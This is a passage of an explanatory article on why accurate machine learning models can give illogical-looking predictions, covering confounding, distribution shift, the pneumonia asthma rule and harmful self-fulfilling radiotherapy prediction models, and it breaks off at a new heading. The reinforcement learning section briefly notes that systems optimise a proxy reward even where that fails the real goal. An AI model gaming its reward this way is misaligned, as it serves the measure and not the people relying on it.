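# Why accurate machine learning predictions can look illogical, and when that is useful or unsafe

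## How learning from data produces predictions without causes

In machine learning, programs derive their rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. These systems now estimate patients' risk of death, select molecules that might kill bacteria, play board games and design circuits. Many are accurate by measures that anyone can check, yet produce outputs that a specialist would call illogical, such as a risk estimate that falls when a known danger is present, or a move that no strong player would make. Some of these outputs were discoveries, while others would have harmed people if anyone had acted on them. Both kinds arise because the systems are fitted to their data to achieve a good score, which does not require a correct account of causes.

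### What a supervised learner does

The commonest form of machine learning is supervised learning. A developer collects past examples, each with some recorded features x (a patient's age and test results, say) and a known outcome y (whether the patient recovered). The developer then chooses a family of functions f that turn features into predictions, with adjustable numbers inside them called parameters, and a loss function, which puts a cost on each mismatch between prediction and outcome. For a numerical outcome the usual loss is the squared difference. A computer adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the n examples as small as it can:

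(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) uses the term empirical risk minimisation for the problem of finding a function with the lowest average loss on the training data. The average loss contains no term for causes, so a feature enters the fitted function if it lowers that loss, whether the feature is a cause or a consequence of the outcome. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data".

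The people who build the models also tend to put prediction ahead of causes. In *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, the philosophers Broadbent and Grote (2022) examined a DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients. DeepMind's researchers asked whether including a given variable improved the predictions, whereas an epidemiologist would have asked whether it was causally associated with the injury. The researchers used what they knew about causes mainly to remove misleading correlations and improve performance.

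A developer who knows the true causal formula may still get better predictions from a different one. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) explains this with a standard decomposition of the expected squared error into three parts: the noise in the outcome itself, the squared bias from using the wrong formula, and the variance from estimating the formula from a limited sample. Researchers testing a theory try to minimize bias, but a developer who only wants good predictions can accept some bias if the variance falls by more.

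Two measures of accuracy are common for models that predict whether something will happen, and neither tests whether a model has the causes right. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will go on to have the outcome. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every predicted probability doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same, but it ruins the calibration. Assigning everyone the average risk gives perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.5. Models with the same AUC can also differ in ways that matter in practice. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows two such models. If false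 alarms must stay below 10% of the cases without the outcome, one can catch 80% of the true cases and the other only 50%.

### Where correlations come from

A feature and an outcome can vary together for five reasons. The simplest is that the feature causes the outcome, just as drought causes poor harvests.

The outcome may instead cause the feature. Mud on a path is good evidence that it rained in the night, and a fever is evidence of an infection. Such features are called anti-causal, and they are often excellent predictors because they are direct effects of what the model has to predict. The data alone may not show whether the feature causes the outcome or the outcome causes the feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains that if rain makes mud more probable, then mud makes rain more probable, so the association is symmetrical.

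An input can predict an outcome without causing it when a third variable, called a confounder, influences both. When atmospheric pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls and soon afterwards a storm arrives. The mercury predicts the storm but has no effect on it. The barometer adds nothing to the forecast once the pressure itself is known, but a model whose data include only the barometer reading will use that reading.

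Sample selection is a less obvious source of non-causal patterns. Older people have more kidney disease in the general population, but the relation can reverse among hospital patients. Older people are in hospital for many reasons, while a young patient is more likely to have something specific and serious, such as kidney disease. When the relation reverses, a model fitted to hospital records will predict a lower risk of kidney disease as age rises.

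Finally, a correlation can arise by chance. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the phase of the moon and air pollution, which are correlated in one small sample but not in a new one. The more features a dataset has for each example, the more such coincidences it will contain.

Several of these sources can affect one model without making it less accurate. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated a population in which smoking raised blood pressure and high blood pressure caused kidney disease. Age also caused kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease led to hospital admission. Diabetes caused kidney disease and led doctors to prescribe insulin, but the simulated records left diabetes out. A model fitted to 20,000 of these hospital patients was well calibrated and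 had an AUC of 0.80 on 100,000 others. Yet its associations would have looked wrong to a kidney specialist. Insulin, which had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation, had the strongest association with the outcome. Smoking, a true cause, mattered least because blood pressure already carried most of its information. Greater age lowered the predicted risk. These results were not caused by a fitting error, and Carriero and colleagues argue that the reversed age effect could be worth keeping in a model meant for similar hospitals.

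The direction of an association can also depend on which other variables the data include. In 1973 the six largest graduate departments at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. Within four of the six, the women's rate was higher. More of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. A model given sex but not department would predict a lower chance of admission for women. If it were also given the department, it would predict a higher chance for women in those four departments.

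All these sources except direct causation yield non-causal correlations, meaning that changing the feature would not change the outcome. Statisticians often call every such correlation spurious. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. In a first sample of 65 papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers might instead call a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a human would not have used it, or because it did harm. A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. For example, the brightness of the night and the height of the tide both depend on the phase of the moon, so a model could predict tides fairly well from moonlight for years, although brightening the night with lamps would not change the tides.

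The word "spurious" is more useful if it covers only non-causal correlations that fail outside the data where they were found. The link between moonlight and tides is then non-causal but not spurious. A decision rule based on a spurious correlation, such as recognising cows in images by the grass they stand on, is a shortcut. It scores well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails elsewhere.

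### Seeing and doing

A non-causal correlation can be useful for prediction and still mislead anyone who acts on it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses notation to distinguish prediction from intervention. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of the outcome Y among cases where X happens to have the value x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone intervenes to set X to x. For the barometer, the two probabilities differ because a storm is more likely when the mercury is low, but pushing the mercury down by hand doesn't change the weather.

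Predictive and causal questions can sound almost identical. An insurer who wants to know whether 16-year-old drivers crash more often than 18-year-olds can count crashes in each group. A legislator who wants to know whether raising the driving age by two years would save lives cannot rely on the same count. The older drivers may be safer only because they have driven for longer. Pearl (2018) argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that passive observation alone can never answer a causal question, however large the dataset and whatever objective the learner optimises.

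Observation combined with assumptions can sometimes settle it. Suppose Z is the only variable that influences both X and Y. Then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the values of Z. In words: compare cases with different X but the same Z, then average the results over the whole population. Everything rests on the premise about Z, and in this simple case, as Pearl points out, the data can neither confirm nor refute it. It would fail, for instance, where a judge's decisions depended partly on a defendant's demeanour, which no file records.

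Drugs for high blood pressure lower the risk of heart disease. But in a model that predicts heart disease from patient records, taking one of these drugs commonly raises the estimated risk, according to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026). The likely reason is that doctors prescribe the drugs to people already at high risk. A statistician can set the drug's weight to its true causal value, but then the predictions get worse. The paper proposes keeping two models, one for the patient's present risk and another for how treatment would change that risk.

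A perfectly calibrated model can be compatible with opposite treatment effects. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which the outcome is Y = X + N × A + noise, where A is the amount of treatment relative to a reference level and N is the effect of each unit. If past patients received A = 1 on average and each unit raised the outcome by 1, treatment added 1 on average. It would also have added 1 if they had received A = −1 on average and each unit had lowered the outcome by 1. In both cases, the best prediction for a patient with X = x is x + 1 and the errors have the same spread, but more treatment helps in the first case and harms in the second. A doctor who is wrong about past practice could therefore take an accurate forecast as evidence against a treatment that works.

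The same gap matters to institutions that allocate help by predicted risk. A college may decide who gets extra advising by predicting which students will drop out, a case covered in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026). But the students at greatest risk may not be the ones advising would help most, since some will leave regardless. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if the aim is the best average outcome, people should be ranked by how much the help would improve their outcomes. That requires two estimates for each person, one with the help and one without.

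### A worked example

A small calculation shows how heavily a learned model can rely on a symptom rather than a cause. Let C be a cause, such as a patient's exposure to a virus, with average 0 and variance 1. The outcome Y is the severity of the illness, with Y = C + noise of variance 1. S is a symptom, such as temperature, with S = Y + noise of variance 0.1. The noise terms are independent of C and of each other.

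C misses Y by noise of variance 1, and S misses it by noise of variance 0.1. The best linear predictor weights each in proportion to the inverse of its noise variance, so C counts 1 and S counts 10:

predicted Y = (1/11) × C + (10/11) × S

Its average squared error is 1/11, or about 0.09, compared with 1 when using the cause alone. The symptom gets ten times the weight of the cause. Yet raising the cause, C, by one unit would raise the outcome, Y, by one unit, while changing the symptom, S, would not affect Y. Anyone who mistook the weights for causal effects would try to change the thermometer reading instead of the exposure.

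Now suppose the sign of S flips in a new setting, as might happen if the sickest patients had taken the most fever medicine and so had the lowest temperatures. With the old weights, the prediction error becomes (20/11) × C + (21/11) × the noise in Y + (10/11) × the noise in S. Its variance is (400 + 441 + 10)/121, or about 7.

| Predictor | Error in the original setting | Error after the sign of S flips | Error when someone holds S at 0 |
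|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S alone | 0.095 | 7.7 | 2 |
| C and S together | 0.091 | 7.0 | 1.8 |

After the flip, the predictor that was best in the original setting does far worse than a constant guess. The flip is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Expecting a model to perform as well on new examples as it did on old ones usually means assuming that both come from the same distribution. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets makes this true of those two sets, so the test score doesn't show how the model would perform after a shift.

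Arjovsky and colleagues use the same example on a different scale. With variances of 10 for C and for the noise in Y, and 1 for the noise in S, the weights on C and S are again 1/11 and 10/11. If the two variances of 10 rise to 20, the weights move to 1/21 and 20/21, but the best weight for C used alone stays at 1. They propose collecting data from several settings and keeping only the relations that hold in all of them. In the example, this means predicting from the cause alone, which makes the error eleven times as large for as long as the symptom behaves as before. A mild shift would not justify that loss of accuracy, because the noise variance of S would have to rise twelvefold, from 0.1 to 1.2, before C alone did as well.

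Sign flips are an extreme case, chosen to make the danger easy to see. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation with the same design, in which shape causes the label and colour agrees with the label 98% of the time in training but 2% of the time in the test. The accuracy of an unrestricted predictor fell from nearly 99% in training to about 14% in the test, while a predictor restricted to shape stayed near 85% in both.

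### Search and reinforcement learning

Other systems optimize a score instead of learning to predict recorded outcomes. A search program generates candidate solutions, such as circuit layouts or sequences of moves, scores each one, and produces new candidates by varying or extending the best. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action, to collect more reward. Neither method needs examples of good answers from people. Unlike supervised learning, reinforcement learning lets the program set variables itself and record what follows, so it can learn the effects of its own actions. Pearl and *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) both make this point. Reinforcement learning loses much of this advantage when the program has to learn from records of what other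 people chose to do. In both methods, the score or reward is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about, and the system will optimize it even where doing so does not serve that goal.

### Why an accurate output can look illogical

A prediction may look wrong to a specialist because it rests on a non-causal correlation. For example, a model fitted to hospital records can rate pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. That prediction can match the recorded death rates even though asthma itself does not lower the risk. People using the model need to check whether the correlation will persist in their setting, and whether anyone will treat the prediction as advice about what to change.

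A prediction that looks illogical may also rest on a real regularity that people have not noticed. Shmueli observes that large datasets often contain patterns too complex for anyone to have hypothesized, and that predictive models can reveal these patterns and so suggest new causal mechanisms. Broadbent and Grote argue that conventional causal research in epidemiology fixes its categories before it tests anything, while machine learning moves back and forth between data and model and might arrive at better categories. They concede that no one had yet applied this approach to a classic problem of observational epidemiology. Until someone tests it, an unnoticed regularity looks the same as a spurious correlation, because both are strange features that improve the model's score. Data from new places can show whether the pattern is stable, and an experiment can show whether it is causal. Both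 checks are harder to design when nobody can name the pattern to test. This happens with an opaque model, one whose path from input to output people cannot follow in terms they can check.

The output may also come from a search through options that people never considered. The chess program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself, so human opening theory and taste did not limit the moves it tried. Such a search can find solutions that score well but that practitioners would not have proposed, and these may surprise them only because they had explored a small part of the possibilities. People can often test such a solution without knowing how the program reached it. A checkmate, for example, wins the game whatever reasoning produced it. A circuit that does well in a simulator still has to be built and tested, because the simulator's score is only a proxy for how the physical circuit performs.

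## Pneumonia and radiotherapy: accurate predictions that misdirect treatment

In the 1990s a group of American researchers tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Hospital treatment cost 18 to 28 times as much as home treatment, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), and patients with mild pneumonia would usually be more comfortable at home. The researchers therefore wanted to predict each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. Their models predicted deaths well, but at least two of them had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

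### The asthma rule

One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia in the late 1980s. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) fitted eight kinds of model to data from 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Clinical experts had picked 46 features with a known or suspected link to death, including age, asthma, blood pressure, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died in hospital.

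Cooper and colleagues chose a measure of error that matched the decision about whom to treat at home. For each model, they took the patients with the lowest predicted risk of death, such as the lowest 30%, and counted how many had died. At 30%, every model had an error rate below 1.5%, or fewer than 20 deaths among about 1,300 patients. The researchers reasoned that such patients "could be safely treated at home", although they wanted this checked, preferably in randomised trials. But every patient in the data was in hospital, so the error rate shows how often the lowest-risk patients die when they get hospital care. A doctor who is thinking of sending them home needs to know how often they would die without it.

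*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, published by Caruana, Lou and colleagues in 2015, reports that the project's most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the features through layers of simple units joined by hundreds of adjustable weights. On one dataset a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard medical method. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. On the 14,199 hospital patients the gap was only about 0.02. The larger gap probably comes from the second group that Cooper and colleagues described in 2005, which had 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home. For that group, the models had to predict severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as deaths.

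The project also tested a program that learned rules people could read, such as one that predicted survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. The rules were less accurate than the neural networks, but the researchers noticed that one predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but according to Caruana and colleagues, the rule reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually put asthma patients with pneumonia straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

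The association between asthma and survival was non-causal, and it was stable as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients the same way. But the model was meant to change who got treatment. If doctors had sent asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk, they would have removed the care that kept the risk low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have corrected it by retraining the networks without asthma patients or without the asthma feature, or by relabelling every asthma patient as a death, although relabelling would have confused intensive treatment with dying. They kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, so a network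 might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk, and no one would notice before the trial. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but a researcher could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

If the neural network's advantage was real, this choice also harmed patients. An AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.86 means a worse ranking of patients by risk, so more of the wrong people would be sent home. The researchers could measure the loss of accuracy but could not count the hidden patterns in the network, so they could not weigh the two harms against each other.

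### An additive model that people can edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients about two decades later with a kind of model that avoids most of this trade-off. They used the same 46 features and the same split into training and test patients. Their model is additive, which means that it computes a separate contribution from each feature and adds the contributions up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

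In this equation, p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each single-feature function f turns the feature's value into a number of points. The fitting program learns the function's shape from the data, so it can bend or jump where logistic regression would only allow a straight line. The last ten terms each depend on two features. The program learns the single-feature functions first, then looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error. It kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

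The points convert easily to probabilities. A patient with a 10% risk has log odds of about −2.2. Being 86 adds about 0.35 points, which raises the risk to about 14%, and being under 50 subtracts about 0.25, which lowers it to 8%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises the 10% risk to at least 23%. Each single-feature function can be drawn as a curve and each pair as a coloured map, so a doctor can look at all 56 terms and see everything the model does.

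On the test patients, the additive model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Two opaque methods, random forests and boosted trees, had AUCs of 0.846 and 0.849. The differences are small, but they show that the researchers did not have to give up accuracy on this dataset to get a model they could read. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of interpretable models more generally.

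The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its function has only two values. An editor can set both to zero, or change them so that asthma adds risk, without altering the rest of the model. With both at zero, the model gives an asthma patient the same risk as a patient without asthma whose other features are identical. That is safer than the original, but the dataset has no asthma patients at home to support it. A positive value for asthma would have to come from medical judgement or another study. The test set cannot confirm the choice either, because the pattern is true among the test patients and removing it should, if anything, slightly reduce the measured accuracy.

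In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises against deleting the asthma column before training. He recommends leaving suspect features in, letting the model become as biased as the data allow, and then editing what it has learned. One reason is that other features can stand in for a missing one. The pneumonia records also list wheezing, chronic lung disease, and a count of each patient's diseases that includes asthma. Without the asthma column, the model could learn part of the pattern through those features, where an editor would be less likely to recognise it. It may do this to some extent even when the column is present, so setting the asthma term to zero does not guarantee a complete repair.

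Chronic lung disease and chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, these patients get care earlier and more aggressively, and they proposed editing the terms if further investigation supported this. Caruana later added heart disease and an obstructed airway as candidates for editing. The 2015 paper has no data to support any of these explanations, and the one for chest pain is harder to assess because two sources label the feature differently. Caruana and colleagues call it a history of chest pain, which suggests a patient who already sees a doctor regularly. The 1997 list of features calls it pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that could be a symptom of the pneumonia itself.

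Doctors' decisions also affected other parts of the model. Patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well, and not because the test makes anyone sicker. The predicted risk also jumped at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the first jump is related to retirement and changes in health insurance, and whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but they do not rule out that the later jump is an artefact. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a zero, which in these records meant either "normal" or "not measured", and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A neural network trained on the same data would have learned these patterns without anyone seeing them.

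### Evidence for the intensive-care explanation

The story of the asthma rule depends on the claim that intensive care lowered asthma patients' risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues state this as fact, without figures or a citation. Caruana is more cautious in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). In that account, the project's doctors thought the rule was probably a true pattern. They said most asthma patients had probably gone straight into hospital, or possibly even into intensive care. Patients with asthma probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. An interview with Caruana in the North Carolina Medical Journal attributes the pattern to early, high-quality care and does not mention intensive care.

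The explanation began as an informed guess by experienced doctors, and the 14,199 records cannot be used to test it because none of the 46 features covers treatment, how long a patient waited before seeking help, or a stay in intensive care. The doctors also suggested that asthma patients were admitted to hospital more readily than others. That may well be true, but everyone in the dataset was admitted, so admission alone cannot explain a difference in death rates among them.

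Admitting asthma patients more readily could also produce the pattern through the selection effect that makes kidney disease seem rarer in older hospital patients. If doctors admitted asthma patients even with mild pneumonia but admitted other people only when it was serious, the asthma patients in the dataset would have been less ill on average. A smaller share of them would have died, even if everyone received the same treatment in hospital. The model's other features measure some of this difference in severity but perhaps not all of it.

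If intensive care kept patients with asthma alive, sending them home could kill many of them. If hospitals had instead been admitting mild cases, some of those patients might have done well at home, but an asthma patient with severe pneumonia would still be in danger. Caruana and colleagues write that people with asthma have a much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. That is medically plausible, but the dataset includes no asthma patients who stayed out of hospital. The case therefore shows how an accurate model could have harmed patients, but it does not measure the harm. No hospital used the neural network, so no patient died because of it.

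Researchers could separate the explanations with better records, which would need to show who went into intensive care, how soon, and how ill they were on arrival. But if a hospital follows a strict rule, even these records won't include similar patients who were treated differently. In the interview, Caruana describes a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If the staff never make an exception, the hospital's records can't show what would happen to such a patient without aspirin, however many patients they cover.

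Caruana concludes more generally that whether the model is correct depends on what someone uses it for. An insurer who wants to set prices and reserve enough money for the patients who will survive needs to know how many people will die under the care they currently get, and the asthma term improves that forecast. Someone deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen under different care, which makes the same term dangerous. Even the insurer can rely on the forecast only while treatment stays the same. If hospitals stopped giving asthma patients special attention, both the financial and medical forecasts would become inaccurate.

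### When withholding treatment raises the AUC

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that monitoring a misleading model's accuracy after a hospital starts using it can completely fail to reveal the problem. The main example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a medical centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to fit a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will be alive after six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new rule they no longer get radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

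Van Amsterdam and colleagues give no numbers for this hypothetical example, so the ones here are invented to illustrate it. A centre has given radiotherapy to 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survived, and 100 with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60 survived. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours would have survived, but still 60 of those with slow-growing tumours. The model fits these past outcomes exactly, so it predicts a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 60% for those with slow-growing ones. The centre now treats only patients whose predicted chance is above 50%.

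To find the AUC, take every possible pair of one survivor and one patient who died. The model gets a pair right if the survivor had the slow-growing tumour and the other patient the fast-growing one. If both had the same kind of tumour, their predictions are equal and the pair counts as half right. Before the change there were 100 survivors and 100 deaths:

AUC before = (60 × 60 + ½ × (60 × 40 + 40 × 60)) / (100 × 100) = 0.60

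After the change there are 80 survivors, 20 of them with fast-growing tumours, and 120 deaths:

AUC after = (60 × 80 + ½ × (60 × 40 + 20 × 80)) / (80 × 120) ≈ 0.71

The new rule costs 20 lives, and the AUC goes up. Every one of the 20 extra deaths falls in the group that already had the worse prediction, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than it did before. The other possible rules make the mistake plainer:

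| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, fast-growing | Survivors, slow-growing | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients predicted to survive | 20 | 60 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Only patients predicted to die | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| No one | 20 | 60 | 80 | 0.71 |

If the centre had treated the patients with the worse predictions, it could have halved the number of treatments without losing any patients. The rule it chose instead saves no more lives than giving no one radiotherapy.

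Doctors sometimes treat patients with a poor predicted outcome less aggressively. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Wu, Rosenfeld and Clermont (2014), in *Using Data-Driven Rules to Predict Mortality in Severe Community Acquired Pneumonia*, list guidance on withdrawing care among the uses of outcome predictions. *Artificial neural networks improve the prediction of mortality in intracerebral hemorrhage* presents inaccuracy as the obstacle to using such models in decisions to limit treatment for bleeding in the brain. But if doctors withdraw care from patients who are predicted to die, and those patients then die, each death counts as a correct prediction, even if treatment would have prevented it.

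### The general result

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a deliberately simple setting. A patient has one feature X with two possible values, either gets a treatment or does not, and has an outcome Y that is 0 or 1. A model f gives the probability that Y = 1 for each value of X, and doctors treat the patients for whom f(X) is above a threshold λ. Two definitions follow:

- The model and threshold are self-fulfilling if the AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.
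- The model is harmful to a group of patients with the same X if that group has worse outcomes under the new rule than under the old one.

The proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the new rule treats only one of two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. It also assumes that both values of Y occur in each group, before and after the rule takes effect.

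Under these assumptions, the model is self-fulfilling if the treatment never makes Y = 1 less likely in either group, and not self-fulfilling if it makes Y = 1 less likely in both. The new rule changes treatment for only one group. In the first case, this widens the gap between the groups' rates of Y = 1, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. If doctors used to treat everyone, the group with the lower prediction loses the treatment and its rate falls further. If they used to treat no one, the group with the higher prediction gains the treatment and its rate rises further.

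According to a second proposition, a model harms a group exactly when the new rule takes away a treatment that was helping the group or introduces one that hurts it. A helpful treatment makes Y = 1 more likely if Y = 1 is a good outcome, and less likely if it is a bad one. Neither proposition includes a condition on the model's accuracy on past data. A high AUC in a validation study at another hospital therefore gives no assurance that the resulting treatment rule will help anyone.

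Whether a change in AUC is good or bad news depends on what doctors did before and what the model predicts:

| What the model predicts and whom doctors now treat | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; treat those likely to survive | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival; treat those likely to survive | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Illness or death; treat those at high risk | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |
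| Illness or death; treat those at high risk | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |

Preventive medicine usually belongs in the third row. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks, and that doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves its rate. Twenty people avoid a heart attack, and the AUC falls from 0.70 to about 0.60 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think this possibility should affect how people read poor results for models already in use, such as the 2021 results from Wong and colleagues for a widely used sepsis model. A low AUC there could mean the model generalises badly, or it could partly reflect doctors acting on the model's warnings.

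The pneumonia project belongs in the fourth row because all 14,199 patients received hospital care and the plan was to stop admitting those at low risk. An accuracy check could have detected the resulting harm. For example, if 5 of 100 asthma patients and 10 of 100 others die in hospital, but 20 of the asthma patients would die at home, a model based on asthma alone would start with an AUC of 0.59. After doctors sent the asthma patients home, its AUC would fall to 0.40, which is worse than chance, because the patients it rated as safer would now die more often. The drop would be much smaller for a real model with 46 features if asthma patients were only a small share of its cases, so the hospital would have to examine their results separately. It would still discover the mistake only after patients had died.

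The radiotherapy result doesn't depend on unusual numbers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated outcomes for many combinations of group sizes and treatment effects, and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. Such harm also occurred when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In the example above, patients with slow-growing tumours keep their treatment, so the 20 deaths and the rise in AUC would be the same even if radiotherapy helped them as much as it helped the others.

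The example is much simpler than clinical practice. Real models use many features, doctors rarely treat everyone or no one before a model arrives, and they don't follow a threshold mechanically. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these complications to future work, so a hospital should not assume that the table applies directly to its own situation. The example still refutes the assumption that a stable or rising AUC shows that a model is safe.

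### Calibration and refitting

In the radiotherapy example, the model becomes poorly calibrated after deployment. It predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment has not changed or the treatment does not affect the outcome. A model that stays calibrated has therefore not changed the outcomes it predicts.

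They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This is slightly overstated, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, and a treatment has other harms. If radiotherapy did nothing for fast-growing tumours, withholding it would leave survival and calibration unchanged and would spare 100 people the side effects, which was the medical centre's original aim.

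Loss of calibration alone is not enough to tell whether patients are better or worse off. The heart-attack model also loses calibration after deployment, but its predicted rate is 40% and the observed rate is 20%, so patients are better off. In this simple setting, the old predictions equal the old outcome rates, so the direction of the error shows whether the new rule helps or harms patients. The rule does harm if survival is lower than predicted, and it helps if there are fewer heart attacks than predicted. In a real hospital, the patients and other treatments may have changed at the same time, so the error may not be due to the new rule alone.

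Refitting a model on recent data is a common remedy for poor calibration, but here it would conceal the harm. The refitted radiotherapy model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, with perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.71. Doctors would then have an even stronger reason to withhold treatment from patients it would help.

### Measuring the effect on patients

Mortality predictions already influence which pneumonia patients are admitted to hospital. *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia Who Received Ceftriaxone* reports that American guidelines recommend a score called the pneumonia severity index to help with that decision. The index uses 20 features to predict death within 30 days and sorts patients into five risk classes, and the advice is to treat the two lowest as outpatients. The index's accuracy alone cannot show that this advice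 is safe, for the same reason that the 1997 error rates could not.

Studying patients who were sent home gets closer to an answer. In *Validating hospital admission criteria for decision support in pneumonia*, Jones, Jones and colleagues (2014) counted how many patients sent home from seven emergency departments in Utah entered hospital within seven days or died within 30 days. This count would include asthma patients who got worse at home. But it covers only patients whom doctors judged fit to leave, who may differ from those a model would send home.

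Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the most reliable way to measure the effect of using a model. Researchers give a randomly chosen group of doctors or other caregivers access to the model, then compare their patients' average outcomes with those of the remaining caregivers' patients. This works whatever the model's AUC and however closely doctors follow it. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier but less reliable, because other treatments and the general death rate may change in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the American and European medicines regulators called for monitoring after deployment but concentrated on predictive performance, which would not reveal the problem with the radiotherapy rule. They also recommend that developers predict outcomes under each possible treatment from the start.

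Grote and Buchholz argue in *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap* that a purely predictive model can usefully guide decisions without this much causal support if it meets two conditions. The model must keep its predictive performance when circumstances change, and people must be able to learn from it when and how to intervene. Their example is a system that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. The staff already know which treatments work, so once an alarm shows them where to look, they need little more to decide what to do. They also point out that causal methods rest on assumptions that are often hard to test, and that randomised trials are expensive and sometimes unethical.

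The radiotherapy rule would pass the first condition if performance means AUC, and it would still lead to deaths. It lacks the knowledge of treatment effects that intensive-care staff use when they respond to an alarm. An alarm is also safer because it directs extra attention to patients who seem to be in danger, and a false one mostly wastes time. Acting on the pneumonia and radiotherapy models would have taken treatment away from patients, based on outcomes that the treatment itself had helped to produce.

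## Knee X-rays that predict beer drinking

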